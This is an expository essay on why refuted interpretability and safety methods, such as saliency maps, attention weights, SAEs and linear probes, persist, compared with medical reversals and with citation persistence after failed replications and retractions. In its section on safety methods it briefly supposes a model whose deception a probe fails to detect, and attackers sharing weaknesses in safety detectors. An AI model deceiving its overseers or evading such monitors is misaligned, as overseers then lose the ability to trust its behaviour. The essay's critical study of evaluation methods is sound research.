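# Why interpretability and safety methods stay in use after negative results

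## What it means for a method to be refuted and still used

Surgeons still often trim torn cartilage from the knees of middle-aged patients, although a Finnish team reported in 2013 that the operation relieved symptoms no better than sham surgery. The team recounts this result in *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for degenerative knee disease* (BJSM, 2020). Medical AI researchers still use guided backpropagation, a technique for marking the parts of an image that drove a model's output. But *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the technique's pictures hardly changed when the model's learned settings were replaced with random numbers.

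Guided backpropagation is a method from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. A modern model consists of millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from them. Interpretability overlaps with AI safety research, which tries to prevent or detect harmful behaviour in AI systems. In both fields, a negative result is a test in which a method fails to do what its proponents claimed, or does no better than a simpler alternative. A refutation is a negative result, a proof or a reanalysis strong enough to overturn a specific published claim. Many negative results fall short of that, for example because the test was small or the testers ran the method badly.

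### What a negative result can hit

The narrowest kind of refutation applies to one claim in one paper. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far a language model's answers drift from its original behaviour when someone draws several answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues for publishing more refutations at machine learning conferences, later work showed that the formula gives only a loose upper limit on the drift. The practice of drawing several answers continued unchanged. Some results that other researchers calculated from the formula may also be wrong, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has gone back to check.

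A paper's claim can also be refuted even when all its numbers are correct. Several groups, one of them writing in *Nature*, reported that image and text generators degrade quickly when each generation learns from the output of the one before. Critics accepted that this conclusion followed from the set-up, but refuted the forecast about future models based on it. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, the critics objected that each new model had learned only from its immediate predecessor's output, and they found little or no degradation once they mixed real data back in.

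Other negative results count against using a method for a particular task. Adebayo and colleagues framed their own test this way. They pointed out that any explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or its training data that leave the explanation the same, and that whether an invariance matters depends on the task. Someone debugging a model needs an explanation that changes when the model changes, but someone who only wants the outlines of the objects in a photograph does not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such techniques, similarly concludes that a map largely insensitive to the model's parameters "cannot, by itself, support strong claims about model-specific reasoning", and it labels the 2018 finding an empirical result, not a theorem. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes even the test's narrower verdict,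 arguing that the outcome depends on the data and the task.

People often disagree about where one task ends and the next begins. When the Finnish knee trial reported its ten-year results, British knee surgeons objected in BASK's *Summary Statement to Guardian Article* (2026) that it had studied removing tissue torn by wear and had no bearing on sports injuries or on stitching a tear. Teppo Järvinen, one of the trial's investigators, agreed that it did not directly address injuries. But in the interview *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy Provided No Benefit Over Placebo Surgery*, he called the distinction between worn and injured tissue "increasingly difficult to support" given other studies.

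A single experiment rarely refutes a whole method, because it covers only a handful of models and datasets, and "the method" is often a family of variants that behave differently. Refuting the whole method takes either a proof that it cannot work under conditions that cover its real uses, or failures on so many tasks, models and datasets that no one can show a benefit for any use.

### Four kinds of continued use

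"Still used", like "refuted", can mean several things. An author may cite a paper to build on its claim, which they accept as true, or may cite it as history or to criticize it. A practitioner may run the method on new data. Researchers may also try to improve the method, often because they know how it fails. SmoothGrad, for example, was meant to remove the speckles in earlier saliency maps by averaging the maps for many slightly altered copies of an image.

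Whether continued use is a mistake depends on what the negative result refuted. Citing a refuted claim as true is an error, even if the method behind it has merit, but citing it as history is not. Running the method is harder to judge, because the answer depends on the task and on what else the user has checked. *Explainable AI-driven diagnosis model for early glaucoma detection* (Muduli, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) runs guided backpropagation and six related techniques on photographs of the retina so that eye doctors can see and trust how a classifier reached its diagnosis. Its reference list does not include the 2018 test. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2026) applies guided backpropagation to simulated heart recordings, but it reports putting the explanations through standard sanity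 checks and having a cardiologist review them. A count of papers that use guided backpropagation would not show this difference.

Citation counts are the most common evidence that a refuted idea persists, but they have a similar weakness. The glaucoma paper cites the article that introduced guided backpropagation to use the technique, while Adebayo and colleagues cite it to test the technique, and a citation database counts each as one citation. Thelwall (2019), in *Should Citations be Counted Separately from Each Originating Section*, writes that the counts "reveal nothing about the reasons why an article has been cited". *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) lists reasons that include borrowing a procedure, giving background, drawing a contrast and defending a claim against attack. Some citations serve only as "concept markers", a shorthand for an idea that readers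 already know.

Analysts can recover part of the difference by reading the sentence around each citation. They need that sentence because intent, as *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) describes it, is a property of the citing act and not of the cited work. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) uses a language model to label each citation as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning. Its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators with a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is usable but rough. The model receives only the citing passage and no information about the cited paper, so it cannot distinguish support for a claim that has since been refuted from support for a sound one. A neutral sentence that repeats the refuted claim as background may well be labeled a mere mention.

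Citation counts are an even worse measure of how much people run a tool or do research on improving it. Some classification schemes have categories for these activities. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), for instance, sorts citations of large AI models into background, uses and extends. But these categories can contain few citations. In a sample of 52 papers on language processing, *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) counts 1,021 background citations, 365 that use the cited work's data or methods, and only 22 that extend it.

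Many people who use a tool do not cite it. *Understanding progress in software citation*, which examines coronavirus research, reports that 82% of the software mentions in its sample had no bibliographic reference. *Best practices to evaluate the impact of biomedical research software* notes that researchers often describe a tool without citing it, sometimes only in a figure legend. An engineer who runs a saliency function from a software library inside a company may publish nothing, in which case no count will include that use.

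### Five interpretability methods

A saliency map is a picture, the same size as the original image, in which brightness marks how important each pixel is to a trained classifier's score for one possible label. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which the program calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change that score (the gradient of the score). Guided backpropagation does the same calculation but discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM, another common variant, uses one of the network's last layers and gives a coarser patch of colour over the region that counted towards the label.

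For each word in a text, a language model computes attention weights, a set of positive numbers that add up to 1 and determine how much information that word draws from each of the words available to it. In "the bank raised its rates", the weights for "its" might be 0.7 for "bank", with the rest divided among the other words. A model computes many such sets across its many layers. Researchers display them as a grid or a heat map and often take the large weights to show which words mattered.

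Shapley values divide a model's output among its input features, using a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose a lending model gives the average applicant 50 points. Anna scores 62 with only her income included, 54 with only her job tenure, and 70 with both. Income adds 12 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 14. Job tenure adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6. The two values add up to the 20-point difference between Anna's score and the average applicant's. With dozens of features, there are so many possible orders that software has to approximate the values.

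A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that analyzes another model's internal activity. Its input is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that the model computes at one layer while processing one word. The SAE converts this list into a much larger set of features, of which only a few dozen may be active at a time, and then rebuilds the original list from those few. It is trained to rebuild the list accurately while using few features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it, for example "legal language" or "errors in computer code". They hope that each feature has one readable meaning, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

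A linear probe takes in the same kind of snapshot, but the researcher decides beforehand what to look for. To build a probe for false statements, the researcher records the model's internal activity, as a list of numbers, on statements already labelled true or false, then fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The probe then produces a single score for each new statement. It is about the simplest classifier there is and takes little compute to train, so it is hard to excuse a more elaborate method that cannot match it.

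### Baselines and proxy metrics

A baseline is a simple method that a new method must beat to be worth using. Imagine a team that wants to help the moderators of an online forum find harassing messages. Its new model finds 82 of every 100 in a test set, while a list of 200 abusive words finds 80 with the same number of false alarms. The word list is the baseline, and the model finds only two more messages per 100 than it does. The comparison is fair only if the baseline is set up properly. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new training algorithm whose inventors reported an improvement over the standard one but had not tuned the standard one properly.

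A proxy metric is a score that is easy to compute and stands in for the usefulness people care about. The forum team's proxy is the share of labelled messages found, which a computer can calculate in seconds. The forum wants fewer people driven away by harassment, but measuring that would take months and a live trial. The model may score well by finding the crude insults that fill the test set, yet miss the sustained campaigns that make people leave. Interpretability researchers rely heavily on proxies because they seldom have a correct explanation to compare against. Adebayo and colleagues observe that visual appeal often guided the choice of saliency method. For SAEs, a convenient proxy is how closely the rebuilt list of numbers matches the original, but this doesn't show whether the features help anyone do anything.

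### Where the method is meant to show safety

Most faulty methods eventually cause errors that people notice. If a technique makes a speech recognizer worse, users see the wrong words on the screen. But a method for showing that a system is safe produces reassurance, which looks the same whether or not it is sound. If a probe for deception gives low scores week after week, the model may be honest, or the probe may miss the form that this model's deception takes, and the scores alone can't show which is true.

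People then act on the reassurance, as when a company releases a model or a doctor sets aside a doubt about a diagnosis. In a hypothetical case from Adebayo and colleagues, someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, trains a model on them and gets the same explanations as from a model trained on the real diagnoses. This would mean the explanations had never reflected the link between scan and diagnosis. They might still highlight parts of the scan that look plausible to a doctor, and so raise the doctor's trust without improving accuracy.

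Safety methods also have to withstand deliberate attacks. A weakness that ordinary users would trigger once in a million attempts becomes common once an attacker finds and shares it, so a good average score is weak evidence of how well the method will hold up.

A detector that misses half of the dangerous requests still catches the other half, so a developer who removes it without a replacement has less protection than before. A negative result of that kind mainly affects how much developers can rely on the detector. The detector may be worth keeping as one alarm among several, even when it is no basis for declaring a system safe.

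## Medical practices that outlive the trials against them

Medicine has better data on this problem than AI research does, because hospitals and pharmacies keep records of what doctors do. A medical reversal occurs when a later, better trial finds that a practice already in use is no better, or is worse, than the one it replaced or than doing less. A reversal does not always lead to de-adoption, which is a decline in a practice's use after evidence against it appears.

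### How common reversals are

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) covers the 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures that leading journals published between 1990 and 2003 and that were each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 reported a benefit. Ioannidis compared them with other studies of the same questions that were of comparable size or better designed. The other studies contradicted 7 of the 45 and found a much smaller, briefer or narrower benefit for another 7. They confirmed 20, and the remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged.

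Other research contradicted the results or found smaller effects for five of the six studies that had not randomly assigned patients to treatments, compared with 9 of the 39 randomized trials. Those 9 trials had a median of 624 patients, compared with 2,165 for the other randomized trials. One trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody could almost halve deaths from a type of blood poisoning, but a trial more than ten times as large found no benefit.

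Ioannidis warns that a larger, later study is not necessarily right, since its patients or their other treatments may differ. The seven contradicted studies covered only four treatments, with three studies on vitamin E and two on hormone therapy. Ioannidis observes that by 2005 no practice guideline recommended any of the four, although the contradictions seemed to have little effect on how often researchers cited the original studies.

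*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 15 years of *JAMA* and the *Lancet* and seven years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It found 3,017 articles on randomized trials of a medical practice, of which 1,373 tested a new practice and 1,644 tested an established one. Of the trials of established practices, 415 had a negative result. The team dropped 19 of these because a systematic review contradicted them, which left 396, or 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested an established practice.

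Neither figure measures the share of medical practice that is wrong, because researchers tend to run trials where they already have doubts, and the editors of three prominent journals chose which trials to print. The definition of "established" was also broad. A practice qualified if a guideline recommended it or if the team could show any regular use outside research. Niven (2015), in *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine*, looked only at intensive care findings that someone had tested again and counted 49% as reversed, a much higher rate.

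Some of the 396 reversals are also weaker than the word "reversal" suggests, because a trial could count as negative if it failed to show a statistically clear advantage. The entry on the sleeping pill zopiclone rests on a trial with 46 people in three groups. In the trial of nicotine patches for pregnant smokers, 9.4% of the women given real patches quit, compared with 7.6% of those given placebo patches. That result is compatible with real patches slightly lowering the odds of quitting, almost doubling them, or anything in between. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no systematic review.

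### Blood sugar in intensive care

Critically ill people often develop high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes a 2001 trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, where using insulin to lower blood sugar to a target of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre reduced deaths. In a second trial at the same hospital, with 1,200 non-surgical patients, the same treatment reduced complications but not deaths. Many professional bodies recommended tight control anyway. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, an American surgical programme also made tight control a standard for judging hospitals, and the practice spread from surgical patients to others.

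The trial that contradicted it, NICE-SUGAR, was much larger. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, randomly assigned 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals to either a tight blood sugar target of 81 to 108 or a conventional target of 180 or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, against 24.9% of the others, or roughly one extra death for every 38 patients. Blood sugar fell to dangerous levels in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others. The trial's weaknesses were that the staff knew which target each patient had and that the average reading under tight control was 115, above the target range. Still, the results did not support the belief that tight control saved lives.

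*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examines blood sugar records from 353,464 patients in 113 American units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven result, 17.2% of patients had readings in the tight range on their first day. After it, that share grew by a relative 1.7% each quarter. The share did not change after NICE-SUGAR. It was 27.5% at the end of 2012, nearly four years later, according to Bejaimal's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence-based literature*. The American College of Physicians had advised against tight control in 2011.

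These figures are an imperfect measure of treatment because the researchers had blood sugar readings but not insulin doses, and some patients have readings in that range without treatment, as the 17.2% at the start shows. The researchers also had no comparison group. The share of patients with low blood sugar did fall by 22% immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so doctors may have given up the most aggressive dosing while keeping roughly the same goal.

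Australia and New Zealand supplied 87.5% of the patients in the NICE-SUGAR trial. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR trial* found that units there had never adopted tight control, despite the recommendations. They therefore had little to reverse. Practice moved slightly towards looser control after the trial, and it moved further in the units that had taken part.

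### Hormone therapy after 2002

Hormone therapy replaces some of the estrogen women lose at menopause. Women who still have a uterus usually take a second hormone, progestin, with it. Doctors prescribed the therapy for hot flushes, but many also believed it prevented heart disease. One large study that followed nurses over time had found 44% fewer coronary events among users. By 1999, American pharmacies were filling 90 million hormone prescriptions a year, for about 15 million women, according to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004).

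The Women's Health Initiative tested the belief in 16,608 healthy women aged 50 to 79, who took either the most common combined pill or a placebo. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, its monitoring board recommended stopping the trial early. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that the hormone group had 29% more coronary disease, 41% more strokes and 26% more breast cancer, but fewer hip fractures and bowel cancers. The absolute harm was small, with a net excess of 19 serious events a year for every 10,000 women, or about one per hundred women over the trial, and the overall death rate did not rise.

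Prescriptions fell month after month. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined pill, were 66% lower than a year earlier. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only estrogen, were down 33%, although the 2002 report did not cover estrogen alone. The decline continued for years. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (2024), which draws on a national health survey, reports that use fell from 26.9% in 1999 to 4.7% in 2020.

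Hormone therapy had already stayed in use after an earlier negative trial. In 1998 the HERS trial found that hormones did not protect women who already had heart disease. *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* reports that in Marin County, California, use of combined therapy fell by only 14% between 1998 and 2001, then by 57.3% between 2002 and the survey of 2006–07. The drug, its makers and the biological theory were the same both times. But the main finding of HERS was a lack of benefit in 2,763 women who were already ill, whereas the 2002 trial found harm in healthy women.

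The fast response may also have gone too far. The 2002 trial tested hormones to prevent chronic disease, not to treat hot flushes. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* adds that the trial's participants were 63 on average, that most were more than ten years past menopause, and that it tested only one type of estrogen and one progestin. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic now consider the treatment underused. The clinic's *Hormone therapy use for menopause declines despite proven benefits, study finds* reports that only about 3.5% of women in their fifties were taking it in 2023.

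In November 2025 the US drug regulator, the FDA, began removing most of the risks listed in the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone drugs, and it has since approved new labels for six products. Prescribing had already started to rise. Sarnak (2026), in *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy*, gives a prescribing rate of 61 per 1,000 patients in early 2026, compared with 18 to 28 in the years to 2024. Some doctors think the correction has gone too far. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, an editorial for family physicians, argues that current accounts trivialize or ignore strokes, lung clots and breast cancer.

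### Surgery on worn knees

There is less evidence on whether operations stay in use. The 2019 list by Herrera-Perez and colleagues includes the trimming of torn knee cartilage, which the Finnish team compared with sham surgery. The list cites a separate American trial, METEOR, published in 2013, which compared surgery with physical therapy in patients who also had arthritis. After six months, the surgical group had improved by 20.9 points on a scale of physical function and the therapy group by 18.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to one estimate from before the trial, American surgeons were performing more than 465,000 of these operations a year. The list reports trial results but not how many surgeons stopped performing the operation.

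The METEOR results suggest why a surgeon might keep operating, since patients in both groups got much better. A surgeon sees only the patients who had surgery, most of whom come back walking more easily, and cannot observe how they would have done with exercises instead. A later review in the list also left some doubt, calling for more research on which patients benefit from which treatment.

### What separates fast from slow

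Doctors gave up tight blood sugar control far more slowly than hormone therapy, even though it caused far more deaths per patient, so the size of the harm does not explain the difference in speed. The extra deaths were nearly impossible to notice on the ward. A unit with 200 such patients a year would expect about 55 deaths instead of 50, and chance alone moves the yearly total by more than that. Low blood sugar, by contrast, appears on a monitor within minutes, and it was the only measure that improved straight after the trial.

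Publicity probably mattered because it reached patients who could stop the treatment themselves. The hormone trial made national news, and a woman who read about it could stop taking her pills the same day. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* cites pharmacy data showing that monthly prescription rates dropped from 12.5% to 9.4% within three months. An unconscious patient on an insulin drip can't make that choice. Changing that treatment means rewriting a hospital protocol, and in 2009 some of those protocols were backed by guidelines and a quality measure. Official warnings may have pushed hormone use down further. HHS, the US health department, blames the FDA's boxed warnings for the collapse, though the pharmacy data show that it began as soon as the trial came out.

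Money explains less of this persistence than one might expect. Hormone manufacturers had a large market to defend, yet they lost much of it within a year. Hospitals that kept tight blood sugar control did so despite the extra work. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* cites an estimate of seven minutes of nursing time for each reading. Payment is a more plausible factor for knee surgery, since insurers pay surgeons to operate, but the METEOR result cannot show whether it matters.

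The availability of a substitute doesn't explain well which practices were dropped and which persisted, either. Intensive care staff had an easy substitute, since they could keep the same insulin drip and aim for a higher blood sugar level. It may have been too easy, because a unit could raise its target a little and consider the matter settled. Women who took hormones to protect their hearts could stop, while those with hot flushes had a harder choice, and some moved to lower doses or vaginal products. For torn knee cartilage, the alternative to surgery is weeks of exercises.

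All three practices had an appealing biological rationale. High blood sugar is associated with death, so lowering it should save lives; estrogen improves cholesterol, so it should protect the heart; the cartilage is torn, so trimming it should help. The rationale for hormone therapy may have helped keep it in use after the milder result of 1998, but was not enough once the evidence of harm was public. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since several conditions changed together in 2002.

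### Which conditions exist in AI research

Interpretability methods have appealing stories too. People readily assume that a bright patch on a saliency map marks the part of the image the model used, or that a feature with a readable name does what the name suggests. Substitutes also exist, often ones that need little compute, such as linear probes. AI researchers can be misled in the same way as the knee surgeon, because someone who sees a plausible explanation seldom also sees the one that a simpler method, or a model with random weights, would have produced.

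Interpretability methods also resemble medical instruments more than treatments. A pulmonary artery catheter is a tube that doctors thread through the heart to measure pressures, and hospitals across the United States adopted it after the 1970s. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list a 2005 trial in which 206 patients with heart failure had the catheter and 207 had only ordinary examination. Complications were nearly twice as common with the catheter (21.9% against 11.5%), and patients who had it spent no more days alive and out of hospital than those who didn't. A later review pointed out that the catheter monitors patients rather than treating them. Defenders of an explanation method can fairly make the same point, but it doesn't settle whether people with the extra information make better decisions.

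Interpretability research mostly lacks the pressures that worked fastest in medicine. There are no patients who can refuse a refuted interpretability method, and if a bad explanation contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the person harmed will rarely know which technique produced it. Insurers don't pay for each use, so they can't discourage use by refusing to pay. No regulator licenses these methods individually, the way the FDA licenses drugs. The FDA approved the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008, at a cost of $88,000 per patient per year, and withdrew that approval in November 2011 because the drug had not lengthened lives. AI research also has no equivalent of a prescription database, so anyone measuring de-adoption has to work mainly from published papers and their citations.

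## Citations after a refutation

In medicine and psychology, several teams have tracked how authors cite a claim after a better study contradicts it. Some teams read the citing papers as well as counting them, to see which authors still supported the claim and which mentioned the evidence against it.

### Vitamin E, beta-carotene and estrogen

In 1993 two observational studies reported that men and women who took vitamin E had about 40% fewer heart attacks and similar events than those who took none. A randomized trial of 2,002 patients also favored vitamin E in 1996. But in January 2000 the HOPE trial found no benefit. Its vitamin E group had 5% more events than the comparison group, with a margin of error from 5% fewer to 16% more, which rules out a reduction close to 40%. In late 2004 a pooled analysis of trials linked high doses to a slightly higher death rate.

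Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, sampled papers that cited either of the 1993 studies. They took every third paper from 1997 (when yearly citations peaked), every second from 2001 and all from 2005. Two readers independently looked at the sentences around each citation and rated the paper's overall stance on vitamin E as favourable, equivocal or unfavourable. A third reader settled disagreements. Of the 172 papers they obtained, seven had cited the studies by mistake or for another purpose. Among the remaining 165, the favourable share fell from 77% in 1997 to 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005, while the unfavourable share rose from 2% to 14% and then to 34%.

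Half of the citing papers still favoured vitamin E five years after HOPE, but there were far fewer citing papers by then. Estimates scaled up from the samples put the number of favourable papers at roughly 123 in 1997, 64 in 2001 and 28 in 2005. Citations of most papers decline with age, so Tatsioni and colleagues compared the two vitamin E studies with everything the same journal had published in 1993. By 2006, yearly citations of the vitamin E studies had fallen to 20% of their peak, while those of the journal's 1993 papers were at 55% of their 1997 level. The two curves ran roughly parallel until 2001 and separated from 2002, about when papers written after HOPE would have started to appear.

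The team then examined how papers published in 2006 treated two other claims. A much-cited 1981 review had proposed that beta-carotene might prevent cancer. Trials published in 1994 and 1996 found no benefit, and two of them found more lung cancer among people taking it. In 2006, 10 of the 16 citing papers (62.5%) were still favourable. For the claim that estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, 29 of 47 citing papers (61.7%) were favourable, but the evidence against that claim was weaker and only two years old. A branch of the Women's Health Initiative had found 49% more dementia among women taking hormones, a difference that could be due to chance.

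Authors who defended vitamin E suggested that the trials had used a synthetic form, had not made sure patients took it with fatty food, had enrolled people whose arteries were already too diseased, or had ended too early. Defenders of estrogen pointed out that the women in the trial were 68 on average, that their hormones came from horses, and that the added progestin might have cancelled out the benefit. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that some of these objections may be valid. But they found almost every conceivable objection, which they thought consistent with "a belief that is defended at all cost". Even a valid objection would explain only how a trial could have missed a benefit, and wouldn't show that the benefit exists.

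Papers that cited the contradicting trial, HOPE, were much less favourable to vitamin E. Among the vitamin E papers from 2001 and 2005, 10 of the 44 that cited HOPE supported the vitamin, compared with 50 of the 68 that did not cite it. (One table in the article swaps the two groups, but the rest of its figures fit only this reading.) Papers in general medical journals were also less favourable than those in specialist journals, where authors often cited the old studies to support their own line of research.

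### Failed replications and rebuttals

A failed replication is a repeat of a study that does not find the original effect. Psychologists have published many since about 2012, including dozens from the large Reproducibility Project in 2015. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, took 98 papers that the project had tried to replicate and compared citations of those that failed with citations of those that succeeded. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, analysed 95 of the project's replications and found little evidence that citations adjusted in response.

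*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) covers 228 papers with failed replications, found through large replication projects and a search for individual replications. It uses each paper as its own control. Its model estimates how citations of such papers normally rise and fall with age, and how far they drop below that curve after a failed replication is published.

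Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose five original studies of four effects, each contradicted by a replication run in many laboratories at once, and read 604 papers that cited them. One effect was ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. The original experiment had 67 participants and found a very large effect, but 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants in total found almost no effect. Another was facial feedback, the idea that a person's expression influences how they feel.

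Outside psychology, Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011) tracked citations of seven fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science* and of the 24 rebuttals published in response. The seven papers received 2,982 citations and the rebuttals 323, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on?* (2011) reports that the team had to add a category for papers that cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the original. Branch and Hilborn were not neutral observers, since they had written rebuttals of one of the seven papers.

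*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent study. It covers more than 3,000 letters, each criticizing a particular paper, published in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and a group of physics journals.

| Study | Papers contradicted | Citations of the originals afterwards | Citing papers that mention or accept the criticism |
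|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel | 98 in psychology, some replicated successfully | 5–9% lower after failure than after success; not distinguishable from zero | Under 3% cite the replication |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 in psychology | 14% lower on average; the gap grows with time | Not measured |
| Hardwicke and colleagues | 5 in psychology | Facial feedback: 56 a year to 41; ego depletion: 191 to 199; little change for the others | Ego depletion: about 20% cite the replication; facial feedback: 13%, rising to 41% |
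| Banobi, Branch and Hilborn | 7 in fisheries science | No decline | 5% of citations are critical |
| Chen and colleagues | About 2,800, mostly in physics | No measurable effect | Letters receive a small fraction of their targets' citations |

The two main psychology estimates are closer than they look. If the margin of error on von Hippel's upper estimate of 9% reaches down to zero, it probably also reaches up to about 18%, a range that includes the 14% Clark and colleagues found. Von Hippel also compared failures with successes, so anything that reduced citations of psychology papers generally would cancel out. Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of successes, and they acknowledge that new methods or growing criticism of old research habits may have caused part of the fall.

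How a failed replication is published may also matter. An individual replication usually names its target in the title, but readers had to look through a long list of studies to learn that the Reproducibility Project had failed to replicate a particular one. The sample of 228 papers includes many individual replications. Clark and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of replication but did not do so.

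Total citations also don't show whether citing papers have become less favourable. After the facial feedback replication, the favourable share of citing papers fell from 88% to 78%. The yearly total also fell by about a quarter, so favourable citations dropped by roughly a third. For ego depletion, the yearly total changed little and the favourable share went from 79% to 77%. Very few of the papers citing it were unfavourable in any year.

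Letters and rebuttals often dispute only one part of a paper, and later researchers may be citing it for another part. A 2006 article on marine biodiversity became notorious for projecting that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048, and it drew at least ten rebuttals. In *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, Branch (2013) checked 664 papers that cited the article and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. Far more cited it on the benefits of biodiversity or on fisheries collapse in general. Most of these citations could have stayed even if every citing author had accepted the rebuttals of the 2048 date.

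### Whether unreliable papers attract more citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects, covering psychology, economics, and social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations each than those that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year and did not change significantly after the replications were published. Of the later citations they checked, 12% acknowledged the failure to replicate.

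Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting, though they say their data cannot test this explanation. Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted fairly well which results would replicate, so reviewers presumably had some idea too.

Raff (2022) reanalysed Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* and found no sign that unreliable papers are cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Raff also objected to pooling fields whose papers receive very different numbers of citations. Raff instead modelled the citation rate in each year, up to ten years after publication, and treated each field separately. This analysis found no link between replication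 and citations in psychology, economics or social science. Raff also added medicine, where papers that replicated had more citations.

Neither objection is decisive, because the original analysis adjusted for differences between the three projects and used robust standard errors, which reduce the problems caused by uneven variance. Raff's sample was also different, with 139 papers from the shared data, and Raff could not work out how the original team arrived at 80. The team probably included a psychology paper only if experts had bet on whether it would replicate. So it is still unclear whether unreliable papers attract more citations. But Raff also found no difference between the two groups in how citations changed over the years, at least in these fields, which does not support the idea that failures sharply reduce citations.

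The reanalysis includes machine learning papers that Raff had tried to reproduce, and the reproducible ones had more citations. This can't show that researchers reacted to the failures, because Raff had kept the titles secret. Papers that are easier to reproduce may be easier to build on. Papers that shared their code also had more citations.

### What retraction does

A journal that retracts a paper declares it invalid as a source of knowledge. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Annual citations per retracted paper fell 60%, from 4.85 before retraction to 1.93 afterwards, while those per comparison paper rose from 3.88 to 4.73. Retraction reduces citations far more than a failed replication does, although it rarely ends them.

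Other comparisons also show a drop in citations. *Does Science Self-Correct?*, a newsletter essay, summarizes a 2012 study by Furman, Jensen and Murray in which retracted biomedical papers received 45% as many citations as their neighbours within a year of retraction, and eventually 20%. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) found that earlier papers on similar subjects to the retracted ones also lost 5–10% of their citations.

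*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024), a review of retracted research on possible markers of disease, found a more pessimistic result. Of 792 retracted articles with citations, 78% were cited at least once after retraction, and 30% were cited more times after retraction than before. But these counts have no comparison group. An article retracted soon after publication has little time to collect citations beforehand, and it might have received many more afterward if it had not been retracted.

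The citations that remain seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, extracted 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. Notorious papers are an exception. Andrew Wakefield's article linking the MMR vaccine to autism received more citations in the 12 years after its full retraction in 2010 than in the 12 years before, but an earlier study, which Hsiao and Schneider summarize, found that 72% of the citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction. Kühberger and colleagues had used the same article as an example of how little retraction does, because an automated service labelled only eight of its citations as contrasting, but the service evidently missed most of the citations that acknowledged the retraction.

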